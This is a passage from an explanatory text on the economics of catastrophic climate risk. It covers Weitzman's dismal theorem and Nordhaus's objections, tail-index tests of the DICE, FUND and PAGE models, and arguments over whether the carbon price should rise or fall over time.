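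These results are weak evidence about the carbon price, however, because the shocks in the model are equally likely whatever people emit. Cutting emissions makes the planet slightly cooler in every case, but it can't make a collapse less likely. The model also ends after 20 years, with warming of about 1 °C, and its value for everything afterwards includes no uncertainty.

The limit of 56 is also a choice. With k = 1.1 the limit would be about 600 and with k = 2 it would be 27, although relative risk aversion at today's consumption can be 2 in all three cases. An analyst therefore can't use evidence on how people treat ordinary risks to choose the limit. When Ikefuji and colleagues tried k = 2, the best cut rose from 8.9% to 11.6%. They regard their results as robust because policy changed little when they changed the inputs slightly. But they had chosen the size of the shocks partly so that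 the probability of catastrophe would match the level they thought governments would accept, and that level isn't evidence of the actual risk.

### Is the tail fat enough?

The usual utility function produces an infinity only if very low consumption is likely enough. In Nordhaus's model, the probability density of low consumption c is proportional to c^k. With η at 2, the expected value of a guaranteed extra dollar is finite only when k exceeds 1.

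In one example in his 2010 draft, he sets η at 2.5 and k at 1.5 and calls the expected value finite, but this combination lies exactly on the boundary, where the expected value is infinite. The probability density times the value of a dollar is c^1.5 × c^(−2.5), or 1/c, so each tenfold fall in consumption adds the same amount to the total, which grows slowly but without limit. The carbon price is still finite in this example. An avoided tonne saves fewer dollars when people are poor, so k + 2 only has to be greater than η.

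Nordhaus then looked for evidence that would limit the tail. For warming, he used 400,000 years of temperature and carbon dioxide records from Vostok, an Antarctic ice core. The two rise and fall together partly because warming releases carbon dioxide, so a simple regression of temperature on carbon dioxide overstates the climate sensitivity and can serve as an upper limit. After reducing the estimate to account for stronger warming near the poles, he got 10.8 °C, and he suggested cutting off the distribution at about 12 °C. Any firm limit on warming removes the infinity in his version of the model.

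Such a cut-off would still allow a catastrophe. Weitzman cites a study by Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber of how much heat the human body can shed. With 11 or 12 °C of warming, more than half of today's population would live in places where, at least once a year, about six hours outdoors would be fatal. The ice core also covers only climates with much less carbon dioxide than today's, so it can't rule out feedbacks that begin in a hotter world. Weitzman's broader answer was that an upper limit on temperature wouldn't be enough, because there would still be no agreed limit on the loss of well-being at that temperature.

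Weitzman and Nordhaus also disagreed about how to combine the 22 studies of climate sensitivity that Weitzman had used. He had averaged the warming that each study gave a 5% chance of exceeding. Nordhaus objected that this overstates the chance of extreme warming. If one researcher estimates a quantity from ten observations and another from 10,000, averaging their margins of error gives a much wider margin than pooling their data would. Weitzman thought this argument applied to repeated samples from one model, whereas most climate scientists regarded the studies as different models. He added that if the correction cut a 5% chance of extreme warming to 2%, he would still find the remaining risk disturbing.

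Fat-tailed warming also needs a steep damage function to have much effect on the carbon price. Weitzman points out that the 2007 version of DICE cuts output by only 19% at 10 °C of warming. If output grows by 2% a year for two centuries, the world ends up 55 times as rich without warming and 44 times as rich with it, so the warming is equivalent to reducing annual growth to 1.9%. The price depends on the tail of the final loss of well-being, which combines the effects of temperature, damage and risk aversion.

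For evidence on that final loss, Nordhaus measured how far output per person fell in every ten-year period from 1950 to 2007 in 188 countries. It fell by at least 15% in 11% of the periods and by more than half in 1.1%. Wars and turmoil in commodity markets explain many of the worst cases. Of 25 of the largest natural disasters, only one coincided with one of the worst economic disasters. That was in Iran, where the revolution was the more likely cause of the economic decline.

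The chance that output falls below a given fraction of its old level shrinks as a power of that fraction. Nordhaus put the power at 4.2 for all disasters and at 2.4 for falls of more than 70%. The expected value of a guaranteed dollar is infinite if η is at least as large as this power. Nordhaus's threshold for η was too high by one, because he used the power for the cumulative probability as if it were k, the power for the density. He concluded that with a power of 3, η would have to be at least 4 for the expected value to be infinite, which he thought implausible, but an η of 3 would be enough. With a power of 2.4, an η of 2 is too low by 0.4, which is less than the standard error of 0.75. For a carbon price based on percentage losses to be infinite, η would have to be at least about 3.4.

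The data are therefore fairly reassuring about an infinite carbon price, but they include little evidence on the most extreme outcomes, and all of it comes from Liberia's collapse. The ten-year periods also overlap, so, as Nordhaus notes, the true margins of error are larger. Liberia could trade with the rest of the world and receive aid from it, which would be impossible if the whole world collapsed.

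Weitzman argued that a policymaker who can't decide between the thin and fat tails shouldn't just average their conclusions, because wrongly ignoring a catastrophe is a far worse mistake than wrongly preparing for one. If one adviser tells a homeowner that houses like theirs hardly ever burn down and another recommends full insurance, the homeowner shouldn't toss a coin. At 700 ppm in the table of concentrations, giving the two curves equal weight makes the chance of 10 °C of warming about 1.7%, roughly half the fat-tailed figure and more than sixteen times the thin-tailed one. But the argument has no natural stopping point, because a third adviser with a still fatter tail would raise the price again, even if the policymaker gave that adviser little credence.

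The tail can be important even if the price settles, which Nordhaus calls weak tail dominance. In *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, the economist John Quiggin (2018) estimates that around half or more of the expected loss of well-being from climate change comes from the tail. He points out that the IPCC's term "extremely unlikely" covers probabilities of up to 5%. Most risks that people insure against, such as car crashes, are extremely unlikely in this sense.

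### From an infinite loss to a price

Even if the expected loss were infinite, the carbon price could be small, because it depends on how much an extra ton of emissions adds to the hazard. Nordhaus observed that the theorem contains no policies. It gives the value of a guaranteed unit of future consumption, but doesn't include emissions or anything else people could do to provide it. If an asteroid could cause an infinite expected loss and nobody could deflect it, the loss would be the same under every policy and would cancel out of any comparison. Nordhaus calls this tail irrelevance.

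Horowitz and Lange (2014), in *Cost–benefit analysis under uncertainty*, accept Weitzman's framework and still find that society should spend only a finite amount, because the infinite value applies only to the first tiny unit that people pass on to the future. Once they have passed on something substantial, nobody in the future has to live on nothing. Larry Karp made a similar argument in 2009.

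Suppose people in the future will normally be so rich that an extra dollar hardly matters to them, but there is a 1% chance they will have nothing. People today can store a fraction of their consumption for them. If η is 2 and there is no discounting, the best fraction is about 9%. It falls to about 1% if the chance of having nothing is one in 10,000, and to 0.001% if the chance is one in 10 billion. Although the first cent stored has infinite value in every case, the best amount to store is finite and shrinks with the probability.

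The argument for an infinite carbon price assumes that a store of goods set aside today would survive the catastrophe. *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* (Millner, 2013) extends Weitzman's model so that this transfer to the future can fail in a bad climate. Emission cuts are more like this unreliable transfer than like a safe store of grain, because if a catastrophe leaves almost nothing, the cuts save almost nothing in dollars.

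Millner also worked out when a policy makes the tail thin enough. Dethier, in *Methodologies of Uncertainty*, sets out the condition:

f > 1 + γ(η − 1)

Here the probability density of extreme warming T falls as 1/T^f, and extreme warming reduces consumption in proportion to 1/T^γ, with γ equal to 2 in DICE. Using estimates of climate sensitivity, Millner found that holding carbon dioxide at twice its pre-industrial level could be the best policy only if η is below 1.5. With η equal to 2, as in the 2007 version of DICE, the expected loss under that policy would be infinite. With Weitzman's own fat-tailed curve, f is about 4 and η could be as high as 2.5, so the limit on η depends on which tail the analyst picks.

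Under the fat tail, 10 °C of warming is about one eighth as likely as 5 °C at every concentration in the table. Lower emissions make every extreme outcome less likely but don't change the shape of the tail, so if the expected loss is infinite at 800 ppm, it is also infinite at 500 ppm. A planner would still prefer 500 ppm, where 10 °C is nearly six times less likely than at 800 ppm. The loss from warming is smaller at 500 ppm wherever an analyst cuts off the tail, but the value of that reduction and the carbon price both depend on the cut-off.

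### Other possible catastrophes

One objection is that if a small chance of disaster justifies almost any spending on the climate, it should also justify almost any spending to prevent asteroid strikes, pandemics and nuclear war. Nordhaus wrote that people who accepted Weitzman's theorem would "dissolve in a sea of anxiety" over all the infinitely bad things that might happen. Weitzman called this guilt by association. He had already listed other serious risks, among them biotechnology, nanotechnology, runaway computer systems and nuclear proliferation, and had given tentative reasons for thinking climate change especially worrying. He replied that each might deserve its own rough estimate, but that this wouldn't make the climate risk any smaller.

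In *Averting Catastrophes* (2015), Ian Martin and Pindyck showed that a society facing several catastrophes can choose badly if it decides whether to avert each one separately. In their model, the benefits of averting separate catastrophes add up, but the costs compound, because each project leaves people poorer and makes the next one harder to afford.

Suppose there are ten possible catastrophes. People would give up 10% of their consumption forever to avert any one of them, and averting it would cost 8%. Averting each one passes a cost-benefit test by itself. But if η is 2, society should avert only three of the ten, and averting all ten would leave people worse off than averting none. If each catastrophe were instead worth 1% of consumption to avert and cost 0.8%, society should avert all ten. Large costs therefore limit how many catastrophes society should avert. Eliminating emissions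 would cost 2.7% of world output by 2100 in DICE-2023, so a moderate climate policy leaves room for other precautions, but the near-total sacrifice that an infinite price implies does not.

Other risks may also change the value of avoiding a climate catastrophe. Dethier, a philosopher at the University of Minnesota, suggests that cutting the risk of climate catastrophe from 1% to zero is worth less if something else will probably destroy civilisation first. But some evidence points the other way, as studies have found that people become more cautious about one risk when they face others. Dethier regards the question as open, but insists that models treat these risks consistently. A model that counts poorly understood climate catastrophes but ignores equally poorly understood ones from other sources will make climate policy look better than it should.

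### Waiting and changing course

Nordhaus and other critics also argued that people can adjust climate policy as they learn more. If the climate turns out to be very sensitive, people will see the warming and can cut emissions faster, so the worst outcomes in Weitzman's distribution may never happen.

Weitzman agreed that this would be a good answer if the climate responded quickly. Smog clears soon after the pollution stops, but carbon dioxide doesn't. By his rough figures, about 70% of the carbon dioxide that people add to the air is still there after ten years, 35% after a century and 20% after 1,000 years. In his 2011 article he used calculations by Susan Solomon and colleagues showing that if all emissions stopped when the concentration reached 800 ppm, it would still be about 650 ppm a century later and 500 ppm after 1,000 years, compared with 280 ppm before industrialization. In 2009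 he knew of no technology that could remove carbon dioxide quickly on a large scale. Reflecting sunlight back into space might cool the planet in time, but he thought it had fat-tailed risks of its own.

The climate also warms slowly, which gives people some time. Warming of 10 °C would probably take several centuries, because the oceans would first have to absorb an enormous amount of heat. But Weitzman warned that this stored heat might release methane from the seabed.

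A chance to change course later lowers the carbon price, but it removes the instability only if correction becomes more reliable as the threat gets worse. Suppose a late correction works nine times out of ten, however severe the threat. Each catastrophe then contributes a tenth as much to the price, but if the total was infinite before, it is still infinite. It is easier to imagine correction becoming less reliable as the threat gets worse, because in the worst cases warming feeds on itself. Weitzman conceded that learning might in principle decide the whole argument and that nobody had yet modelled it properly.

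### A dispute about which outcomes to count

Dethier argues that Nordhaus and Weitzman disagree less about the facts than about which possibilities an adviser should include. In his 2008 book *A Question of Balance*, Nordhaus assumed that no outcome would wipe out humanity, yet he stressed how uncertain catastrophic outcomes were. Weitzman never said such outcomes were likely. As Dethier reads them, both accept that nobody can put a reliable probability on the worst cases, but Nordhaus leaves those cases out, while Weitzman thinks the uncertainty is a reason to include them.

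Nordhaus's reasons are partly practical. A single modeller can't cover every uncertainty, so he would leave that to panels with varied expertise, and meanwhile base policy on best guesses and revise them. Weitzman appeals to precaution. Dethier compares their disagreement to a puzzle in the theory of knowledge, in which someone does a sum and then learns they may have taken a drug that impairs arithmetic. Some philosophers think the person can keep the answer while doubting their own reasoning, and others think the doubt should lower their confidence in the answer. Nordhaus resembles the first group and Weitzman the second.

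Dethier concludes that better data or theorems are unlikely to settle the matter, and that economists should instead work out whether the two approaches lead to different policies. If they don't, Nordhaus's is better because it is simpler. The choice also bears on discounting, since someone who wants a low discount rate out of concern for future people has a similar reason to count the catastrophes that might happen to them.

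The exchange over the 22 studies supports this reading. Weitzman was willing to lower his probability of extreme warming from 5% to 2% without changing his advice. But Dethier's account fits the book better than what Nordhaus wrote afterwards. By 2010 Nordhaus was estimating the tail from ice cores and economic disasters and concluding that it was too thin to produce an infinity, which is a factual claim. In the article he published in 2011, he wrote that tail events need careful analysis and that no universal rule determines when cost-benefit analysis applies. The dispute over changing course is also mostly factual, because it depends on how long carbon dioxide stays in the air and how soon people could detect trouble.

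Whether counting the worst cases would change the advice also depends on facts. Dethier cites work by Weitzman and by In Chang Hwang, Richard Tol and Marjan Hofkes in which fat tails justify a much higher carbon tax. Ikefuji and colleagues found almost no effect on policy, but in their model emissions could not change the probability of shocks. How much a tonne of emissions changes the probability of the worst cases is a question for climate science, and economists can't settle it by deciding which outcomes to include.

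In Weitzman's example with two futures, the carbon price depends heavily on which catastrophes the analyst includes. With the slowly falling probabilities and η at 2, including catastrophes that leave people with as little as a hundredth of normal consumption raises the price by only about a third. Adding the two worse ones, which almost nobody would survive, raises it to almost nine times its level without any catastrophe. Two economists who disagreed only about survivable outcomes would therefore arrive at fairly similar prices.

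## Whether the price settles down in computer simulations

Weitzman proved the dismal theorem for a simple two-period model, but governments take their carbon prices from larger models. Economists have checked whether the average price in those larger models settles as they add Monte Carlo runs. It settles in DICE and PAGE, but in FUND, the third model that American officials used, it does not settle when the discount rate is low.

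### How a few runs can dominate the average

As a modeller adds runs, the average price usually moves a lot at first and then settles, because each new run has less weight. An unstable price can look settled for thousands of runs, then jump when one run produces enormous damage, drift back down and jump again. Adding more runs doesn't settle it, because some produce even greater damage.

Economists use the tail index, k, to measure how quickly larger results become less likely. In a power-law tail, the chance of a result above x falls in proportion to 1/x^k. If k is 1 or less, doubling x cuts that chance by no more than half. The results between x and 2x then add at least as much to the average as those between x/2 and x, and so on for every further doubling, so the average has no finite value.

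Suppose a tonne always does at least $10 of damage, and the chance that it does more than x dollars is (10/x)^k. The table shows the damage exceeded by one run in 1,000 and by one in 100,000, and how much a single run with that much damage adds to the average.

| Tail index | Largest result in 1,000 runs | Added to the average | Largest result in 100,000 runs | Added to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
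| 3 | $100 | 10 cents | $464 | half a cent |
| 1.5 | $1,000 | $1 | $21,500 | 22 cents |
| 0.75 | $100,000 | $100 | $46 million | $464 |

The average settles at $15 if the tail index is 3 and at $30 if it is 1.5. If the index is 0.75, the average never settles, and the largest run typically adds more dollars to it after 100,000 runs than after 1,000.

When the index is between 1 and 2, the average settles slowly because the variance is infinite. At 1.1, ten times as many runs reduce the typical error by only about a fifth, compared with about two thirds when the index is above 2.

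### A regional collapse in FUND

Richard Tol, who developed FUND, looked for this kind of instability years before Weitzman's article. FUND (the Climate Framework for Uncertainty, Negotiation and Distribution) estimates damage to farming, health, water supplies, coasts and other things separately for each region. In *How Large is the Uncertainty about Climate Change?* (2000), Tol gave every input a probability distribution and checked whether the spread of the results kept growing as he added runs. He published a version of it in 2003.

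The spreads of temperature, income per person and total climate damage as a share of output stopped growing, but the spread of the social cost of carbon increased in sudden jumps. Tol traced the problem to run 383, in which water became so scarce in Central and Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union that the region's economy collapsed. As income there fell, the discount rate became negative, so later damage counted for more than earlier damage. He also used equity weights, which count a dollar lost in a poor region for more than a dollar lost in a rich one, and the weight on the collapsing region grew even faster than the discount factor.

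Tol concluded that the uncertainty seemed too large for cost-benefit analysis. With equity weights and damage counted up to 2200, the average price was infinite whether he set the pure rate of time preference, ρ, at 0%, 1% or 3%. Without the weights, and with ρ at 1%, it was about $2 per tonne of carbon dioxide. (Prices from FUND studies are usually per tonne of carbon, and these are conversions.)

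The infinite average came entirely from the final 50 years of the simulation. When Tol stopped counting in 2150, the weighted price at the same ρ was finite, at under $3. In the same paper, he warned against relying on the model's results after 2100, which extend earlier trends. He still argued that nobody could dismiss the collapse as an extreme scenario, because even a small chance that it reflects reality makes the average infinite. The mathematics is correct, but it lets one simulated collapse in the late 2100s determine today's price.

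Anthoff and Tol (2010), in *Climate Policy under Fat-Tailed Risk*, repeated the exercise with a later version of FUND that had 16 regions and almost 900 uncertain inputs and ran to the year 3000. They assumed no special chance of disaster, but they drew all the inputs at random, and some combinations were catastrophic. Average well-being was still drifting up and down after 9,000 of the 10,000 runs.

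To check whether the drift was more than ordinary noise, they borrowed a test that economists use to find out whether a series, such as a price over time, tends to return to a stable level, and replaced time with the number of runs. If the average never settled, a series that looked at least as stable as theirs would still turn up 10.4% of the time. That is above the usual 5% threshold, so they could not rule out that the average would never settle. This is weak evidence for a fat tail, because failing to rule out a possibility does not show that it is true. Anthoff and Tol later acknowledged that the test was designed for a different purpose.

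With a tax that started at about $14 per tonne of carbon dioxide in 2010 and rose with the interest rate, the average moved much less than it did without climate policy, though it still didn't settle. A tax ten times as high made it drift more than the lower tax did, because the cost of cutting emissions slowed growth enough to create bad outcomes of its own.

### The tail index in three models

Anthoff and Tol (2021), in *Testing the Dismal Theorem*, estimated the tail index directly instead of using the borrowed test. They ran DICE, FUND and PAGE 100,000 times each. They call a tail fat if its index is below 1, thick if it is between 1 and 2, and thin if it is 2 or more. The DICE results looked like a lognormal distribution, which is fat-tailed by Weitzman's broader definition but always has a finite average.

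If large results follow a power law, a graph of the logarithm of each result's size against the logarithm of its rank is a straight line, and its slope gives the index. It is hard to decide how many of the largest results belong to the tail. Anthoff and Tol used every cutoff from the ten largest results to the largest tenth of all results and combined the estimates. They also used six statistical methods. The table gives the combined estimates from the most common method, maximum likelihood, with equity weights for FUND and PAGE. DICE has a single region, so it needs no equity weights. As before, η is relative risk aversion.

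| Discounting | DICE | FUND | PAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0.1%, η = 1 | 6.6 | 0.54 | 3.6 |
| ρ = 1%, η = 1 | 9.0 | 0.62 | 3.5 |
| ρ = 1%, η = 1.5 | 9.0 | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| ρ = 3%, η = 1 | 17 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Constant rate of 2.5% | 16 | 1.03 | 3.5 |
| Constant rate of 3% | 17 | 1.27 | 3.6 |
| Constant rate of 5% | 24 | 3.2 | 3.7 |

DICE and PAGE have thin tails in every row. FUND has a fat tail when ρ is low, because the worst damage comes in the distant future and a low discount rate gives it more weight. Equity weights make only a modest difference. When ρ is 1% and η is 1, FUND's index is 0.62 with them and 1.0 without them.

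Raising η from 1 to 1.5 makes FUND's tail thinner, although in Weitzman's two-outcome formula a higher η makes an infinite result more likely. This is probably because the economy grows in most runs, so a higher η raises the discount rate and reduces the present value of distant damage. Weitzman's formula omits discounting and includes only the extra weight that a higher η gives to people who have become poor.

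Average prices alone don't show how reliable the estimates are. With ρ at 1% and η at 1, the average price per tonne of carbon dioxide was $19 in DICE, $27 in PAGE and $4 in FUND. FUND's average is low partly because the model counts benefits of warming, such as fewer deaths from cold, lower heating bills and faster plant growth. FUND's price was also the least reliable of the three, with a standard deviation of $28, more than six times its average. In DICE, the standard deviation was less than half the average.

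Anthoff and Tol conclude that the constant discount rates of 2.5%, 3% and 5% used in recent official American estimates do not produce a fat tail. The table supports this only narrowly. FUND's index is 1.03 at 2.5%, but one of their other methods gives 0.88 at that rate and 0.85 at 3%. Even if the average exists at these rates, it settles very slowly.

### The tail of the published estimates

Anthoff and Tol also applied the test to 2,786 estimates of the social cost of carbon from 148 papers. The tail index was 1.23 with all estimates weighted equally, 1.08 when they gave more weight to the estimates that each paper's authors preferred, and 1.22 when they also weighted the papers by quality. The standard errors were between 0.34 and 0.46, so the true index could easily be below 1. They could neither reject nor confirm the dismal theorem. In the abstract of the published article, *Testing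 the Dismal Theorem* (2022), they call this "qualified support" for the theorem.

The weights had a much larger effect on the average. For estimates with ρ at 1%, the average was $268 per tonne of carbon dioxide with equal weights, $22 with quality weights and $11 with weights based on the authors' preferences. Many of the highest figures are therefore ones that their authors presented as sensitivity tests.

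The 100,000 runs of FUND show how probable different levels of damage are if the model and its inputs are right, whereas the published estimates differ partly because economists disagree about discounting and because some papers test extreme assumptions on purpose. A very high price in a paper shows that its authors thought the case worth calculating, but it is little evidence that the case is probable. Their fat tail may therefore reflect the range of economists' assumptions more than the risk of catastrophe. Anthoff and Tol see an advantage in the published figures, because authors and referees have had a chance to remove results that a computer produced by extending formulas too far.

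### Damage functions and capped inputs

Anthoff and Tol attribute the difference between FUND and DICE to the models' damage functions. In DICE, warming divides consumption by a number that grows with damage, so consumption shrinks but never reaches zero. In FUND, warming subtracts a sum of money. If the sum is as large as a region's income, nothing is left to consume, and the usual utility function gives an unlimited loss. They call FUND's damages additive, but these differ from Weitzman's additive damages, which reduce well-being directly and leave consumption unchanged.

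PAGE also subtracts damages, but its tail is thin. Its inputs have triangular distributions, each with a minimum, a most likely value and a maximum, so the model never draws a value outside the limits its builders chose. The tail of PAGE's results gets thinner towards the extremes, as one would expect if the inputs were reaching those limits.

Dietz (2011), in *High impact, low probability?*, had earlier tested PAGE without the limits by replacing two of its triangular distributions with ones that had no maximum. For climate sensitivity, he fitted a curve to a very large set of climate model runs, which gave a 1% chance of a value above 14 °C. For the exponent in the damage function, he chose a distribution with a 10% chance of a value above 3. He ran the model to the year 2200, 1,000 times for each set of inputs. The table gives the percentage of runs in which climate damage reached a given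 share of world consumption at some point.

| Inputs and emissions | Over 75% | Over 90% | 100% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangular, no climate policy | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Without a maximum, no climate policy | 7.2% | 6.2% | 5.9% |
| Triangular, greenhouse gases held near 550 ppm | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Without a maximum, held near 550 ppm | 2.0% | 1.7% | 1.3% |

Damage can exceed total consumption in PAGE because it includes the money value of things people don't buy, such as health and natural ecosystems. At least one region lost everything in 14.4% of Dietz's runs without climate policy, compared with 2.3% for the triangular inputs.

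The usual utility function doesn't work for negative consumption, so Dietz had to cap damage at just under 100% of consumption. The expected loss of well-being then depended heavily on the cap. If η is 2, raising the cap from 99% to 99.5% roughly doubles the loss in every run that reaches it. The discount rate could still matter, since most of the catastrophes came after 2150 and a planner who discounts heavily gives them little weight.

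Dietz's probabilities are open to doubt. A 1% chance of a climate sensitivity above 14 °C looks too high compared with the IPCC's current range, and he admits that the 10% chance of an exponent above 3 was arbitrary. But his experiment is good evidence that the caps on PAGE's inputs keep its tail thin. The share of runs in which the world lost everything rose from zero to nearly 6%, while other parts of the model stayed the same.

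### Whether the best tax accelerates

*Climate Policy Under Fat-Tailed Risk* (Hwang, Reynès and Tol, 2011) uses DICE to study how the best carbon tax changes as uncertainty grows. It takes this approach because a computer can handle only a finite number of possible outcomes, so every average it calculates is finite. If the tax rises at an increasing rate as uncertainty grows, it probably has no upper limit, but if it rises at a decreasing rate, it may have one.

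They divided the possible values of climate sensitivity, from 0 to 25 °C, into 1,000 steps and gave each a probability. The model then chose the single policy that did best on average across all 1,000. Ackerman and colleagues had instead found the best policy separately for each random draw, which assumes that planners know the climate sensitivity before they act.

To increase the uncertainty, Hwang and colleagues widened the distribution of the feedback strength, g, in the formula that Weitzman used for climate sensitivity. The best tax rose with uncertainty, but the rise did not accelerate. They got the same result with other damage functions, with uncertain costs of cutting emissions and with a different value of η.

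The result is more impressive because climate sensitivity in Hwang and colleagues' set-up has a very fat tail. With g following a bell curve, the chance of a sensitivity above T falls in proportion to 1/T when T is large. This means the tail index is 1, so the average climate sensitivity doesn't exist. The cap at 25 °C removes the most extreme values. If g averages 0.65 and has a standard deviation of 0.13, for instance, the cap removes about 1% of the probability, which is the most they allowed. They report that raising the cap as high as 500 °C hardly changed their main findings.

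Two features of the model help to explain this result. First, its rate of warming is adjusted to make every climate sensitivity match observed warming, so an extreme sensitivity has to come with very slow warming. Most of the extra heat would then arrive so late that discounting makes it almost irrelevant. Second, DICE's damage function never reduces output to zero. An economist who rejects either assumption has little reason to accept the result.

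Hwang, Tol and Hofkes (2016), in *Fat-tailed risk about climate change and climate policy*, later listed conditions under which cutting emissions can stop a fat tail from dominating the carbon price. The conditions include a limit on warming, low risk aversion, low damage costs and a utility function with a limit. Weitzman and Nordhaus had already argued about most of these, so a simulation that assumes them can't settle their disagreement.

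### Limits that modellers build in

A finite set of simulation runs can't directly reproduce the infinite average in Weitzman's theorem. That average can be infinite even if consumption never reaches zero, as long as very low consumption is likely enough. Dietz points out that each run leaves people with either something or nothing, so he could test only for the more extreme case of complete loss.

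Economists estimate the tail index by extrapolating. They measure how quickly the largest observed results become rarer and assume that results larger than any run has produced follow the same pattern. In FUND, the pattern changes within the observed results. The index is below 1 if the tail includes only the largest 0.5% of results, and above 1 if it includes more.

Extrapolation also can't reveal risks that the modeller has ruled out. If every input has a maximum and damage can never be total, a model will have a thin tail however dangerous the real climate is. The thin tails of DICE and PAGE therefore show that a price from those models is stable enough to calculate, but they are not evidence against Weitzman, who doubted that anyone knows what those limits should be.

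Modellers sometimes add limits just to make the calculation work. DSICE, the version of DICE with random shocks, describes economic growth with bell curves, which have no maximum or minimum. Cai explains that he and his co-authors replaced the curves with a finite list of possible values, which keeps the model's expected values finite. The DSICE prices that include uncertain growth depend on this replacement.

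FUND's fat tail is no more conclusive about the real climate. It depends on a region's income falling to almost nothing while the rest of the world gives no help. Anthoff and Tol (2010) called for further work that would include income transfers from other regions, which might prevent such a collapse. Like Weitzman's λ, a floor under consumption would make the average finite but dependent on the level of the floor.

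Anthoff and Tol recommend that modellers routinely run tests like theirs before anyone uses a price in policy, and that governments avoid using an average price if the tests indicate that none exists. This advice has become more relevant as official discount rates have fallen. Of the settings they tested, the closest to the EPA's central values are a ρ of 0.1% with an η of 1 or 1.5, for which FUND's tail index was 0.54 and 0.66 respectively. The EPA used newer damage estimates in place of FUND's, so only a test of its own 10,000 results could show whether its average price is stable.

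## Whether the price should rise or fall over time as the risk becomes clearer

Even when simulations produce a stable estimate of the carbon price, the price will change from year to year as the economy grows, the planet warms and people learn more about the danger. Most economists who model the climate expect the best price to start low and rise. A smaller group, using methods from finance, argues that it should start high and fall, because people know least about the risk now and early emission cuts insure them against the worst outcomes.

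### Why most models give a rising price

Under the best policy in DICE-2023, the carbon price is $50 a tonne in 2020 and $125 in 2050, a rise of about 3% a year. It rises because a tonne does more damage in dollars when the economy is larger and the planet is hotter. It starts low because most of the harm falls on people who will be much richer, and the discount rate reduces the present value of that harm.

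Clean technology gets cheaper in DICE, but this lowers the carbon price only once there are no emissions left to cut. Until then, the planner responds by cutting more emissions, and the price still follows the damage from one more tonne.

Olijslagers and colleagues worked out how several kinds of risk change this path. In their simplest case the price grows as fast as the economy. It grows faster if damage steepens with warming or if warming makes tipping points more likely. It grows more slowly if uncertainty resolves gradually, but they still conclude that policymakers should expect a rising price.

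### The sign of the risk premium

Bob Litterman, a partner at the hedge fund Kepos Capital, explains the case for a falling carbon price in *What Is the Right Price for Carbon Emissions?* (2013) by comparing emissions with financial assets. Suppose three tonnes emitted today will do exactly $100 of damage in 30 years, and a government bond that pays $100 on the same date costs $60. Litterman argues that the right charge is then $60, or $20 a tonne. Real damage is uncertain, and its value today depends on whether it comes when people are rich or poor.

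Suppose people in the future are equally likely to be twice as rich as today or no richer, and η is 2. An extra dollar is then worth a quarter as much as today if they are twice as rich, and the same as today if they are no richer. In each row of the table, the average damage is $100 and there is no discounting for time itself.

| How damage varies | Damage if people are twice as rich | Damage if they are no richer | Value today |
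|---|---|---|---|
| Higher when people are rich | $150 | $50 | $43.75 |
| The same in both cases | $100 | $100 | $62.50 |
| Higher when people are poor | $50 | $150 | $81.25 |

The middle row is the value of the expected damage. The difference between it and each of the other rows is the risk premium, which is −$18.75 in the first row and +$18.75 in the last. In general, for each future year,

price = E[m] × E[D] + cov(m, D)

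where D is the damage from the tonne, m is the value of an extra dollar in that year compared with today, and the covariance, cov(m, D), is positive if damage tends to be high when dollars are worth most.

The climate beta builds the same idea into the discount rate. It is positive if emission cuts pay off mostly in good times, as shares do, and negative if they pay off mostly in bad times, as insurance does. DICE-2023 uses a beta of 0.5, which gives a near-term discount rate of 4.5%. With a beta of −0.5, the same method would give −0.5%.

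Economists disagree about whether the risk premium raises or lowers the carbon price because they disagree about whether economic growth or the climate is more uncertain. Litterman points out that if growth is more uncertain, climate damage narrows the range of future incomes, so the premium lowers the price. The premium raises the price if the climate is more uncertain and a few possible futures include a ruinous catastrophe. Litterman calls the probability of such a catastrophe unknowable but prefers to err on the side of caution.

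A formula in which both kinds of uncertainty appear together comes from van den Bremer and van der Ploeg (2021), in *The Risk-Adjusted Carbon Price*. Among the effects they separate are prudence and insurance. A textbook version, for growth that varies from year to year like a bell curve, shows how these two work:

discount rate = ρ + ηg − ½γ(1 + η)s² + beta × γs²

Here s is the standard deviation of yearly growth and γ (gamma) is risk aversion, while η now describes only how much people dislike uneven consumption over time. The first two terms are Ramsey's rule. The third reflects prudence, since people save more when the future is uncertain, which lowers the safe interest rate. The last reflects insurance and has the same sign as the beta.

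If s is 3%, γ is 10 and η is 1.5, prudence lowers the rate by 1.1 percentage points. Insurance raises it by 0.9 points if the beta is 1 and lowers it by 0.9 if the beta is −1, so uncertainty lowers the rate by 0.2 points in the first case and by 2 points in the second. If η is only 0.5 and the beta is 1, uncertainty raises the rate by 0.2 points and the price falls. This fits the result that uncertain growth reduced the price in DSICE, where the dislike of uneven consumption was weak.

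The beta also affects how the price changes over time. Litterman reasons that the price should rise at the rate used to discount the damage, as the $60 bond climbs to $100. With a positive beta, the price starts low and rises quickly, by the 3% to 5% a year that most economists propose. With a negative beta, it starts higher and rises more slowly, or falls if the discount rate is below zero. Litterman compares this to cycling down a mountain road towards a sharp bend above a cliff. A confident rider brakes gently and then harder, while a rider who fears going over the edge brakes hard at once and eases off later. The price rises at exactly the discount rate only if all of a tonne's damage comes at the end, as the bond's payment does. If the tonne does damage throughout, its price rises more slowly because some of the harm has already happened.

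### A tree of possible futures

Litterman later built this argument into a model called EZ-Climate with Kent Daniel of Columbia Business School and the climate economist Gernot Wagner. They describe the model in *Declining CO2 price paths* (Daniel, Litterman and Wagner, 2019), which treats carbon dioxide in the air as an asset with a negative return.

Daniel and colleagues first had to deal with a problem in the ordinary utility function. Shares have earned much more than government bonds over the long run, which suggests that people strongly dislike risk and that η should be high. But a higher η also raises the discount rate, so assuming that people dislike risk more makes future climate damage count for less. If η is 7, with the EPA's ρ of 0.2% and growth of 1.5%, Ramsey's rule gives a rate of 10.7%, and $1,000 of damage a century from now counts as 4 cents today. When Daniel and colleagues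 raised η, the early carbon price fell to almost nothing.

Epstein–Zin preferences avoid this by using two numbers, γ for risk and η for time. Well-being, U, is worked out backwards from the last period in two steps:

Q = (E[U_next^(1−γ)])^(1/(1−γ))

U = [(1 − w) × C^(1−η) + w × Q^(1−η)]^(1/(1−η))

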